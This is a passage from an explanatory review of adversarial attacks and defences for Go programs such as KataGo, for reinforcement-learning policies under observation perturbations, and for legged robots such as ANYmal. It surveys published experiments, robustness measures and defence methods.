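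With 256 visits, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of games against each adversary it trained on, and it kept beating the earlier ones. But the ninth adversary, which KataGo had not trained against, won 42 per cent of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. Every adversary in the series used a ring, though the rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. A human who could defend against one adversary could almost certainly defend against all of them.

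The researchers also trained new adversaries that, like an outside attacker, had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo. One of them, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used for the final KataGo, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits. This adversary leaves many of its stones open to immediate capture. KataGo could save its ring by capturing one of them, but instead fills one of its own last empty points.

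Another new adversary had a similar record, winning 91 per cent of its games at 512 visits and 5 per cent at 4,096. It passes for its first few moves. *Iterated adversarial training*, also on the researchers' website, gives several possible reasons for this but no firm explanation, since KataGo's network receives only the last five moves of the game's history.

### Is the network's design to blame?

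All the Go programs known to be vulnerable probably use convolutional networks. Each layer of these networks combines information from neighbouring points, so it takes many layers to combine information from distant parts of a ring. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether stones are safe, which would fail on large rings.

To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate all parts of the board to each other in every layer. They estimate that it plays at a superhuman level with 65,536 visits. A slightly weaker set-up, with many parallel search threads, won two of three games against professionals.

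Without extra training, the original cyclic adversary won 2.5 per cent of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a ring, and found it easier to beat than any of the defended versions of KataGo.

The 16-layer transformer was also vulnerable on smaller boards, where it should have coped better if the problem were that it had too few layers to analyse a large ring. The retrained adversary could beat it on a 13-by-13 board, and the researchers built a position on an 11-by-11 board that fooled it at 512 visits. Black was winning, but the transformer gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, that estimate dropped to 1.7 per cent. Convolutions are therefore not necessary for the weakness, although a much deeper transformer or another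 design might still avoid it.

### Self-play, or too few examples?

These programs also all learn through self-play. Large rings are rare in normal games, and a program that only plays copies of itself is unlikely to explore them. Tseng and colleagues consider this a likely cause of the weakness. Consistent with this, their transformer became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it grew stronger through self-play. But they had no equally strong Go program trained in another way for comparison, so they cannot rule out a more general problem with deep learning.

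KataGo may just need more examples of the attack. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions in which one small change completed or broke a ring without affecting the best move or which player was ahead. The change dramatically altered KataGo's evaluation. The network's internal activations differed most in a few channels of its 26th layer. Wu's adversarial training had altered the same channels, so the extra examples evidently changed the relevant part of the network.

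However, they did not teach KataGo a general rule. Neither more than a year of training on rings nor nine rounds of attack and defence protected it from new kinds of ring. But the examples were fairly narrow. The hand-made positions never made up more than a few tenths of a per cent of self-play games, and each adversary in the nine rounds started from the previous one. Tseng and colleagues think that a large and varied enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program.

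The gift attack and the fresh adversary's attack may have a different cause from the cyclic attacks. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research posted on the Alignment Forum, suggested that they work by delaying the disaster until just beyond what the network can foresee. Both attacks become much less effective when KataGo searches more deeply, as we would expect if this is right. The best cyclic attacks still work against much deeper search, so this explanation doesn't account for them.

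### Three standards of robustness

Since no Go program plays perfectly, an adversary with unlimited resources could always beat it. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose three more practical standards.

A program is human-robust if it never loses in a situation where an ordinary skilled player could have taken over and reliably done much better. An all-knowing observer chooses when the human takes over, but the human gets no hindsight. None of the defended programs comes close to this standard. A skilled player facing a ring could capture the stones inside it, and one facing the gift attack could decline to give the stones away.

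Training-compute robustness is the cost of the cheapest successful attack. For a program $\pi$ and a tolerated win rate $p$,

$$R_p(\pi) = \min \{\, C(\nu) : \nu \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least a fraction } 1 - p \text{ of games} \,\}$$

where $C(\nu)$ is the computation used to train the adversary $\nu$, which may use no more computation per move than $\pi$. Testers can only find an upper limit, because someone may discover a cheaper attack. Dividing by the cost of training $\pi$ gives a relative figure. At $p = 0.5$ this should not exceed 100 per cent, since an attacker could repeat the program's own training and win half the games.

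Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve as the program searches more. The researchers compare this with how quickly its results improve against a copy of itself that always does the same amount of search.

| Program under attack | Adversary | Adversary's training cost relative to the program's | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million |
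| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic | 13% | 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 9% | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 26% | 59% at 4,096, 42% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Fresh cyclic | 5% | 81% at 512, 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 467% | 78% at 65,536 |

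The compute figures include the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from. Wang and colleagues report 14 per cent for the original attack because they used a lower estimate of the compute needed to train KataGo.

The transformer had received only 563 GPU-days of training (days of work by one Nvidia V100 processor), far less than the 2,632 its adversary had received. Most of the adversary's training had gone into the original attack on KataGo, and adapting it to the transformer took 409 GPU-days. The result shows that a transformer can have the weakness, but not that an attacker starting from scratch could find it with little compute.

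The percentages for KataGo can mislead in the other direction, because they compare the compute used for an attack with all the compute used to train KataGo. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Learning to resist a known attack takes comparatively little compute. Most of it goes into finding attacks to train on, and someone else could still find any attack the developer misses.

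### Populations of opponents

Training against a varied population of opponents might reveal such attacks earlier. Czempin and Gleave found that this helped in small games, and both Wang's and Tseng's groups suggest trying it in Go. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, trained in a league that included agents meant to exploit the others.

In a related method called policy-space response oracles, the developer repeatedly computes an equilibrium mixture of the policies found so far, trains a best response to that mixture and adds it to the population. If every response were an exact best response, the mixture would approach an equilibrium of the full game. But in a game as large as Go, each response comes from another imperfect training run, which could fail to find the cyclic attack just as self-play did.

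The nine rounds somewhat resembled training against a population, since KataGo's training data still included games against every earlier adversary. They are only weak evidence against using larger populations, because the adversaries were so similar. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the 2022 KataGo network took 21,681 GPU-days to train, so adding 20 opponents that each took as much compute would bring the total to about 455,000 GPU-days. Smaller opponents would need less compute, and the success of an adversary with a million parameters suggests that they could still be useful.

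Tseng's group also mentions DeepNash, which learned to play the board game Stratego by approximating an equilibrium directly. Stratego's game tree is about $10^{175}$ times larger than Go's, so size alone may not rule out such methods for Go.

### Newer versions of KataGo and other games

KataGo has continued to improve since these tests. In May 2024, its training site added a larger type of network, which Tseng's group did not attack because adapting their software would have taken extra work. KataGo's highest-rated network dates from April 2026. The ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, so they could keep rising even if all the networks shared a weakness to rings. KataGo's May release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), announced experimental support for training transformers. Tseng's results give little reason to expect that switching to transformers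 alone would remove the weakness.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and call for similar attacks on strong programs in other games. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) applies a related idea to models that learn board games by predicting the next move. The attacker makes only legal moves, always choosing the one after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. Another version chooses the move that causes the largest error in a probe, a small program that reconstructs the board from the model's internal activations. These attacks test whether a model has learned the rules, whereas KataGo plays legal moves even when it loses its rings.

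## How much harm can small errors in an agent's observations do?

An observation perturbation is a bounded change to a policy's input that leaves the true state of the world unchanged. The adversary edits the observations directly, whereas a Go opponent or a wrestler can influence them only through its own moves. In a video game, for example, the adversary can change the image of the ball without moving the ball itself. In the worst published cases, such changes made a simulated robot walk in the wrong direction.

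### Attacks on single frames

Researchers already knew that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture could make an image classifier mislabel it. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tried the same technique on policies for four Atari games. Each policy received the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack computes

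$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the image and $J(x)$ is a loss that rises as the policy gives less probability to the action it currently prefers. Every pixel moves by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. This takes only one gradient calculation per frame.

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the attack often cut the score by half or more. The smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004, so saving the altered image in that format would erase the attack. An attacker would therefore have to change the pixel values in software, after the camera captures the image. Another version of the attack changed a few pixels by a large amount, and in Pong it drew a false ball below the real one. Perturbations computed for one policy also harmed other policies trained on the same game, though usually less.

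### When a wrong action matters

Huang's group attacked every frame. Lin, Hong and colleagues pointed out in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) that most of these attacks are wasted. In their Pong example, a perturbation at step 25, when the ball is far from the paddle, does not affect the score. At step 84, when the ball is about to arrive, a perturbation makes the paddle go down instead of up and miss the ball.

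A game of $L$ steps offers $2^L$ ways to choose which frames to attack, too many to search. Lin's group used a shortcut, attacking only when

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s)$$

exceeds a threshold. The quantity $c(s)$ is large when the policy strongly prefers one action to another, which suggests that the choice matters. In five Atari games, this attack reduced the score as much as attacking every frame, with about a quarter as many perturbations. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, used a different guide, the policy's value function, which estimates future return.

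Counting how often an attack changes the policy's action can therefore overstate the danger, because many wrong actions are harmless. The count can also understate the danger, because a series of individually harmless actions can lead to a disaster. Lin and colleagues demonstrated this with a second attack, which steers the agent to a state the attacker chooses. A video-prediction model forecasts where 2,000 candidate action sequences would lead, and a search refines the 400 that end closest to the target. The attacker then perturbs the current frame so that the policy takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again at the next step. The attack reached its target more than 70 per cent of the time.

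### The state-adversarial model

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues formalized such attacks as the state-adversarial Markov decision process. The adversary shows the policy a false state $\tilde{s}$ from a permitted set $B(s)$, while the environment still transitions from the true state $s$. In their experiments, $B(s)$ contains every reading in which each number is within $\epsilon$ of its true value.

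When the agent's policy is frozen, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which its reward is the negative of the agent's. The adversary never needs to randomise, because some deterministic rule for choosing false readings always does at least as well as any random one.

Zhang's group also proved a limit on the damage. Let $V_\pi(s)$ be the policy's normal value in state $s$ and $\tilde{V}_\pi(s)$ its value under the best adversary. Then

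$$\max_s \big[V_\pi(s) - \tilde{V}_\pi(s)\big] \le \alpha \, \max_s \max_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s})\big)$$

$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max |R|$$

The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of actions. If no permitted false reading changes the policy's action probabilities much, the adversary cannot do much harm.

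In practice the bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is about 19,800, but a policy's value can't fall by more than 100. The bound is therefore informative only if false readings shift the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. It has been useful mainly as a guide to what to penalise during training.

### A robot shown the wrong cell

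A small example shows how an attack can work without any flaw in a neural network. A robot moves along a row of three cells, A, B and C, and can go right or down. Below B is a trap worth −1, and below C is a goal worth +1. Reaching either one ends the run. Moving into a wall leaves the robot where it is, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The adversary may tell the robot that it is in its true cell or in a neighbouring one in the row.

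Without an adversary, the best policy is to go right in A and B and down in C. In A, the adversary gains nothing by reporting B, because the robot goes right either way. In B, the adversary reports C, so the robot goes down into the trap. If the robot starts in C, the adversary keeps reporting B, and the robot pushes against the wall forever.

| Policy | Value in A | Value in B | Value in C |
|---|---|---|---|
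| Right, right, down, with no adversary | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Right, right, down, against the best adversary | −0.90 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Always down, against the best adversary | 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Down 14% of the time in every cell, against the best adversary | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.62 |

The policy in the last row ignores its readings, so false ones cannot affect it. It does much better in B than the normal policy does under attack, although it sometimes walks into the trap by chance. In C, always going down is better still. To achieve a value of 1 in C against the adversary, a policy must go down whenever the reading is B or C, which makes it fall into the trap from B. So no policy that relies only on the current reading is best in every cell.

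Zhang and colleagues proved that this can happen, using a loop of three states. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic policy that is best in every state. In their example, that policy's value falls from 100 to 0 under attack, while a policy that chooses its actions by coin toss keeps a value of 50. Policies with memory can avoid the problem. For example, a robot that remembers starting in state A and moving right once can infer that it is in state B, whatever its sensor reports.

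### Weak and strong attacks

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, approximately solved the adversary's decision problem by training a neural network with proximal policy optimisation. This requires no access to the tested policy's weights. They compared this attack with simpler ones on several simulated robots, including the four-legged Ant, whose policy receives 111 numbers, and the one-legged Hopper, whose policy receives 11. All attacks on a given robot had the same limit $\epsilon$. The table shows average return over 50 episodes. The "smooth" policies come from a defence described below.

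| What the adversary optimises | Ant, ordinary | Ant, smooth | Hopper, ordinary | Hopper, smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5,687 | 4,292 | 3,167 | 3,705 |
| Nothing (random noise) | 5,261 | 4,986 | 2,101 | 2,710 |
| A value estimate left over from training | 4,934 | 4,805 | 1,464 | 3,789 |
| The largest change in action | 1,759 | 4,662 | 1,410 | 2,652 |
| A newly learned value function | 268 | 3,412 | 794 | 1,130 |
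| The whole return (trained adversary) | −872 | 2,511 | 636 | 1,076 |

The leftover estimate is often a poor guide because it can be inaccurate for actions the policy rarely takes. Looking for the largest change in action avoids that problem but doesn't account for whether the change does any harm. The newly learned value function accounts for later consequences, but assumes the policy acts normally from then on. The trained adversary also accounts for the false readings it will show later.

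A tester who used only the leftover value estimate would conclude that the ordinary Ant policy keeps 87 per cent of its return under attack, but the trained adversary made the same policy walk away from its goal. On the smooth Hopper policy, the attack based on the leftover estimate did less damage than random noise, a clear sign of a poor test. The trained adversary cut that policy's return to 29 per cent of normal, although results varied widely between episodes.

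The researchers tried many settings for the two strongest attacks and reported the most damaging, so part of the difference comes from extra effort. This approach is reasonable when looking for the worst case. As with trained opponents in games, the true worst-case return could be lower than the lowest one found.

### Attacks that keep the reward high

All these adversaries try to lower the return, and an operator might notice the drop. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) studied policies that must maximise reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. They found that an adversary can make such a policy exceed the limit by trying to raise its reward.

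The best safe policy has, by definition, the highest return of any policy that respects the limit. If false readings raise its return, they must therefore also make it break the limit.

The attack also worked on trained policies, which are only approximately optimal. In one task, a simulated car earns reward for driving fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost when it crosses a boundary or breaks a speed limit. Under attack, its cost rose from 0.16 to 184, but its average return also rose, from 561 to 625, so someone who monitored only the reward would think the car had improved.

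The return stayed at or above its normal level in four of the six tasks. In the other two, which involved driving or flying in a circle, it fell sharply, so the attack was no longer stealthy. An attack designed to change the agent's actions as much as possible often lowered the reward without causing many violations. The researchers suggest that this attack sometimes kept the robots away from danger. A low return may be a poor sign of danger, so a tester who cares about safety has to give the adversary a safety objective.

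Training on these attacks cut the car's cost under attack almost to zero but reduced its normal return by about 10 per cent. When the car had to drive in a circle, the same training reduced its normal return by about 40 per cent.

### Smoothness penalties

The obvious defence, training on attacked observations, worked badly in early tests. When Zhang's group attacked half of Hopper's training steps in 2020, the resulting policy had a normal return of only 174, compared with 3,168 for an ordinary one. They proposed adding a penalty to the usual training loss instead:

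$$\lambda \sum_s \max_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s})\big)$$

Here $D$ measures how much the policy's output changes, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The developer must choose $B(s)$ in advance. The penalty follows from the bound above, but that bound is so loose that a small penalty in training guarantees very little about the return.

Smooth policies can still hold up well under attack. On a simulated humanoid whose policy observes 376 numbers, the strongest of five attacks cut the ordinary policy's return from 5,271 to 884, while a smooth policy's return fell only from 6,624 to 6,074. These tests predate the trained adversary, which did more damage to smooth policies on other robots.

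Smoothness can also lower the normal return, which fell from 7,117 to 3,632 on a running robot called HalfCheetah. It helps little where neighbouring states require different actions, as in the row of three cells. In Liu's safety tests on Ant, the attack that raised the reward caused as many violations in smooth policies as in ordinary ones.

### Alternating training and memory

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained the policy and the adversary in turns, holding one fixed while the other learned. With a fixed adversary, the policy's task is partially observable, because the same reading can come from several true states. The researchers therefore gave some policies a recurrent network, which carries information from earlier steps. In a small grid world, an exact planner with just eight memory states almost eliminated the adversary's effect.

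The researchers trained 21 agents with each method and reported the one with median robustness. The worst return is the lowest across hundreds of adversaries of six types.

| Training method on Ant | Normal return | Worst return found |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,687 | −872 |
| Memory only | 5,696 | −513 |
| Smoothness penalty only | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| Alternating training with memory | 5,612 | 716 |
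| Alternating training with memory and smoothness | 5,359 | 3,765 |

Memory alone hardly helped, so the policy has to learn how to use it against false readings. The combined method did best on all four robots, but on Hopper the strongest attack still cut its return from 3,291 to 1,772. Alternating training does not guarantee that the policy will withstand an adversary stronger than those used in training. It also takes a lot of computation for games with image inputs, because the adversary must learn to control thousands of pixels.

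### Reasoning about the true state

Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, have the agent keep a set $M_t$ of possible true states. After each action, it works out which states it could have reached from $M_t$, then keeps only those consistent with the new reading:

$$M_{t+1} = \{s' : T(s' \mid s, a_t) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in M_t\} \cap B(\tilde{s}_{t+1})$$

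The agent then chooses the action with the highest worst-case value across the remaining states. In the row of three cells, a robot that starts in A and moves right would keep only B as a possible state, even if the sensor reported C.

This requires a known limit on the false readings, a model of how the environment changes, and a period of training without attacks. For problems with continuous states, the researchers train a recurrent network to estimate the set. They prove a bound on the lost value, but only for a simpler algorithm that does not use neural networks or past readings. The bound also grows with the number of states.

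In a continuous grid world with large perturbations, the researchers' agent averaged 177 points against a trained adversary, while an ordinary agent averaged −36 and a smooth one −68. Each average covers only 10 episodes. The researchers do not resolve whether an attacker could manipulate the agent's beliefs.

For Atari games, Sun and Zheng use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. Changing each pixel slightly almost always produces a frame that the game could never display, and the model turns it back into a plausible one. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, perturbations of 15/255 reduced a smooth agent to −20, while Sun and Zheng's agent scored 19.3. An ordinary agent with the diffusion model scored 18.8, so cleaning the image accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Pixel attacks may therefore be easier to defend against than early results suggested,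 provided the agent has time to run the diffusion model.

### Detection and denoising

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) puts two recurrent networks in front of the policy without changing the policy's weights. The first learns to reproduce normal sequences of observations and flags an observation that differs too much from its output. The second then replaces the flagged observation with an estimate of the true one. This second network learns from recorded observations to which the researchers have added attacks, so training it doesn't require making a robot fall.

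The method relies on false readings looking different from normal ones. Without an attack, the policies kept 91 to 100 per cent of their return. Under attack, the method had a higher average return than alternating training in 6 of 10 comparisons and a higher worst return in 5.

Xiong's group also tested attackers who knew about both networks and tried to fool them together with the policy. The return was 28 per cent lower than under the original attack in the worst case, but 63 per cent higher in another. An attacker who knows more can always use the original attack, so a higher return means the new attack was poorly optimised. The true worst-case return for this defence could be considerably lower than the tests indicate.

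### Certified bounds

A certificate is a proof that no permitted perturbation can change a policy's output by more than a stated amount. For a policy that picks the action with the highest score, a program calculates lower and upper bounds on each action's score over $B(s)$. If the chosen action's lower bound is above every other action's upper bound, no attack within $B(s)$ can change the choice.

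In 2020, Zhang and colleagues measured how often they could prove this for policies trained with their smoothness penalty, allowing each pixel to change by 1/255.

| Game | Actions certified | Score without attack | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 100% | 30 | 30 |
| BankHeist | 98.4% | 1,235 | 1,232 |
| RoadRunner | 47.5% | 44,638 | 44,732 |

In Pong, the program certified that no attack could have changed any action in the runs it checked, so no attack could have changed the scores of those runs. In BankHeist, about one action in 60 has no certificate. If an attacker changes one of those actions, the game may continue into states that nobody has checked, and the remaining certificates no longer apply. For robots with continuous actions, a certificate only limits how much an attack can change each motor command. Small differences still accumulate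 over hundreds of steps, and the researchers consider a guaranteed return infeasible for most tasks.

A policy without a certificate may still be robust. A second version of their Pong policy, trained with a different method of finding the worst perturbation, also scored 21 under attack, yet the program could not certify any of its actions.

In a survey of research from 2021 to 2025, Wu and colleagues still list generalisation, computing requirements and scaling to larger problems as priorities for future work on defences.

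### Who can change a sensor reading?

Few attackers can edit a robot's sensor readings fifty times a second. Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list ten kinds of attack on observations and classify none of them as physically feasible. They apply that label only to their attack on the environment itself, such as changing a road surface. They suggest an attacker could reach the observations by infecting the image-processing software or altering images sent over a wireless link. But someone with that much access might be able to send false commands to the motors, which would be simpler. Huang's group proposed painting marks on a road to confuse a car, but tested only changes to the input images.

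The better argument for these tests is that sensors make errors even without an attacker. Satellite positioning can be several metres out, and a walking robot's estimate of its own orientation can drift. A policy that survives the worst error within the sensor's known accuracy will survive all the others in that range. If it fails, the developer still needs to know how likely such an error is. Random noise within the same limits reduced the ordinary Ant policy's return by only about 7 per cent, so the trained adversary's result is almost no guide to how often that policy would fail in normal use.

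Real errors may do more harm than random noise because they often persist. A badly calibrated sensor can be wrong in the same direction at every step, while independent random errors tend to cancel out. But the usual set $B(s)$ lets every number vary separately, so an adversary can report that a joint is speeding up while its angle stays the same. A more realistic test would search for the worst errors that the sensors could actually produce, including slow drift and constant offsets.

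## Can realistic disturbances make a capable walking robot fall?

Most attacks on observations have used simulated robots and false readings that no real sensor would produce. Shi and colleagues ran a more realistic test on ANYmal, a four-legged robot whose controller had previously worked in a demanding underground robotics contest. They based the adversary's limits on field experience and then repeated an attack on the physical robot. Errors of up to 3 degrees in the robot's estimate of its own orientation, combined with badly timed commands, made it lose its balance.

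### Training on random disturbances

Developers normally prepare robots for disturbances with domain randomisation, which means randomly varying the simulator's settings during training. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used it to train an object detector only on simulated camera images with unrealistic random textures. The detector located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. They argued that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world may look like just another variation. For walking robots, developers also add sensor noise and random pushes.

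The developer has to choose how widely to vary each setting. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) compares a narrow and a wide range for a two-legged robot weighing 19 kilograms. The narrow range includes payloads of up to 3 kilograms and friction coefficients from 0.4 to 1.2. The wide range includes payloads of up to 20 kilograms and friction coefficients from 0.05 to 1.5, which covers the paper's two hardware tests, a 15-kilogram load and an oiled floor. But the paper describes policies trained on the wide range as conservative, meaning that they give up some performance to handle the whole range. Policies trained on a narrower range can fail just outside it. In *Physics Filtering Favors the Generalization of Robot Learning* (2026), a four-legged robot trained on terrain with difficulty levels from 0 to 0.90 failed at levels from 0.92 to 1.00.

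Even within the chosen range, random disturbances rarely form the most harmful sequence. Suppose a robot falls only if ten consecutive pushes each point in a harmful direction, and only a quarter of all directions are harmful at each push. About one in a million random ten-push sequences would make the robot fall, whereas an adversary that observes the robot can choose a harmful direction every time.

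### Training against an adversary

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues replaced random disturbances with an adversary, a second agent that applies forces to the robot. They reasoned that simulator errors act like extra forces. For example, unexpectedly high friction resembles a force opposing the foot's motion. The controller and the adversary take turns learning, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the controller's.

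The researchers tried this on five simple simulated bodies. In tests without disturbances, the best policy for a two-legged walker scored a return of 5,854, compared with 5,418 after ordinary training. For the one-legged Hopper, the two methods were about equal. The new policies also performed better when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the friction of the ground.

Some of the adversary's tactics were easy to understand. In one task, a cart had to balance a pole. When the cart was moving fast and the pole was upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to keep the pole up. A push in the opposite direction would have done less harm, because the cart could have slowed down.

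Pinto's group warned that very large forces make learning unstable. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, address this by having the adversary maximise a ratio instead of the controller's cost alone:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \lVert w_t \rVert^2\right]}$$

Here $c_t$ is the controller's cost and $w_t$ is the disturbance. Doubling every force quadruples the denominator, so it benefits the adversary only if the cost more than quadruples. On a simulated double pendulum, this method produced a lower cost than its competitors at every force tested. The advantage was smaller on a single pendulum, and the experiments did not include a walking robot.

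### Setting realistic limits

Shi's group attacked controllers that had already been trained. The simpler of their two main targets receives only 48 numbers, which describe the robot's current state and its command. The other, which Miki and colleagues developed, has a memory and receives 341 numbers, including 208 measurements of the height of the surrounding ground. Team CERBERUS used it in winning the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US competition for robots in underground environments.

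The adversary attacking Miki's controller could change the operator's commands, the estimated orientation and the forces on the feet. It could change each value by at most a tenth of that value's limit per 0.02-second step.

| What the adversary changes | Limit | Largest change per step |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded speed, forwards and sideways | ±0.5 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| Commanded turning rate | ±0.5 rad/s | 0.05 rad/s |
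| Estimated roll, pitch and yaw | ±3° | 0.3° |
| Forces on the feet | ±15 N | 1.5 N |

The researchers did not alter the joint readings because modern joint sensors have negligible errors. Orientation estimates are less reliable. On a flat indoor floor, their errors reached almost 3 degrees when checked against a motion-capture system. Uneven or slippery ground makes the errors larger.

### Rewarding falls

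The adversary's training objective was

$$\max \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(-1_{\text{alive}} + r_t\right)\right] - \lambda \prod_i \lVert W_i \rVert_\infty$$

The term $-1_{\text{alive}}$ is the penalty for each step without a failure. The second term, $r_t$, rewards progress towards a failure:

$$r_t = c_1\, g_z + c_2\,(\omega_x^2 + \omega_y^2) + c_3 \sum_j \max\left(0, \frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_j^{\text{lim}}} - 1\right)$$

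The quantity $g_z$ is −1 when the robot stands upright and increases as it tips over. The next part measures how fast the trunk is rocking, and the last measures how far each motor's torque $\tau_j$ exceeds its limit. The adversary can use these rewards to learn whether it is getting closer to causing a fall, even before it has caused one.

To check which parts mattered, the researchers trained adversaries with different rewards.

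| Adversary's reward | Training iterations until convergence | Did the robot fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 240 | Yes |
| Negative of the controller's own reward | 320 | No |
| No penalty for steps without a failure | 280 | No |
| No reward for tilting and rocking | 650 | Yes |
| No reward for excessive torque | 720 | Yes |

An adversary rewarded with the negative of the controller's reward can gain more by making the robot walk badly than by making it fall. Suppose a stumbling robot loses half a point per step. An adversary that keeps it stumbling for 500 steps gains 250 points, but one that makes it fall after 50 steps gains only 25, because the run ends there. The version without a penalty for surviving probably failed for a similar reason, since the adversary could keep gaining points by rocking the robot as long as it stayed up.

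A robot can do its task very badly without falling. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) describes a simulated humanoid that was told to walk at 0.8 metres a second. When the researchers gave its joints a stiffness it had not encountered in training, it slowed to 0.06 metres a second but kept stepping.

Training the adversary on the negative of the controller's reward can still work if a fall loses the controller enough reward. *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots* (Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto, 2022) gives the reward for a standard simulated humanoid, which includes five points for every time step regardless of what the robot does. A fall forfeits all later points, so an adversary that minimises this reward has a strong incentive to cause one. The negative reward also makes sense when poor task performance is itself the failure,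 as when a drone strays from its path.

### Why the attacks had to be smooth

The last term of the objective, the smoothness penalty, discourages abrupt changes in the adversary's output. Without it, the adversary learned a "bang-bang" strategy, swinging its disturbances back and forth between their extremes. This could make a simulated robot fall, but the real orientation errors that Shi's group recorded rarely switched between positive and negative like this. The limit on changes per step does not prevent this strategy, since it still allows a swing from one extreme to the other in 0.4 seconds.

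The penalty applies to the weights of the adversary's network. For each layer, $\lVert W_i \rVert_\infty$ is the most that the weights can magnify a difference between two inputs, measured by the largest change in any one number. The product of these values over all layers limits how much the whole network can magnify a difference. If three layers have values of 2, 3 and 1.5, inputs that differ by 0.1 produce outputs that differ by at most 0.9. A robot's state usually changes little from one step to the next, so a small product makes the attack change gradually too.

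### Push tests and the learned adversary

The simple controller had to walk forwards on flat ground at 0.4 metres a second. The adversary could push its body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, about a fifth of the weight of a 50-kilogram robot, but sideways in only one direction. Shi's group compared it with four standard push tests within the same limits:

- a constant push of random strength and direction
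- random pushes that changed every two seconds
- pushes at full strength in random directions, also changing every two seconds
- a random impact lasting 0.2 seconds

None of these tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials, and most human volunteers also failed to cause one. The learned adversary succeeded every time. Since one of the standard tests always pushed at full strength, the adversary's advantage must have come from the timing and direction of its pushes.

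The researchers trained another controller with random forces of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. It withstood stronger attacks than a controller trained without random forces, but an adversary with the same 100-newton limit still made it fall.

### Attacks on the contest-winning controller

Adversaries that could change only the commands, only the orientation estimate or only the forces failed to make a robot running Miki's controller fall. Adversaries that could change any two of these succeeded, although they had more possibilities to search through. A manufacturer that tested each kind of disturbance separately would have missed this weakness.

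On the physical robot, the researchers attacked only the commands and the orientation estimate, because they could not accurately reproduce the simulated forces. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance both in simulation and on hardware, where they stopped the run just before the robot hit the ground. When they scaled the errors down to 2 degrees, the robot stayed on its feet both in simulation and on hardware.

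This result does not establish 2 degrees as a safe limit, because the researchers had scaled down an existing attack. An adversary trained from the start with that limit might find a better one. It is also unclear how often such a fall would happen in normal use. Errors of almost 3 degrees do occur, but the adversary coordinated them with harmful commands, and real errors would coincide with such commands only by chance. The match between simulation and hardware still shows that the fall was not just a product of simulator errors.

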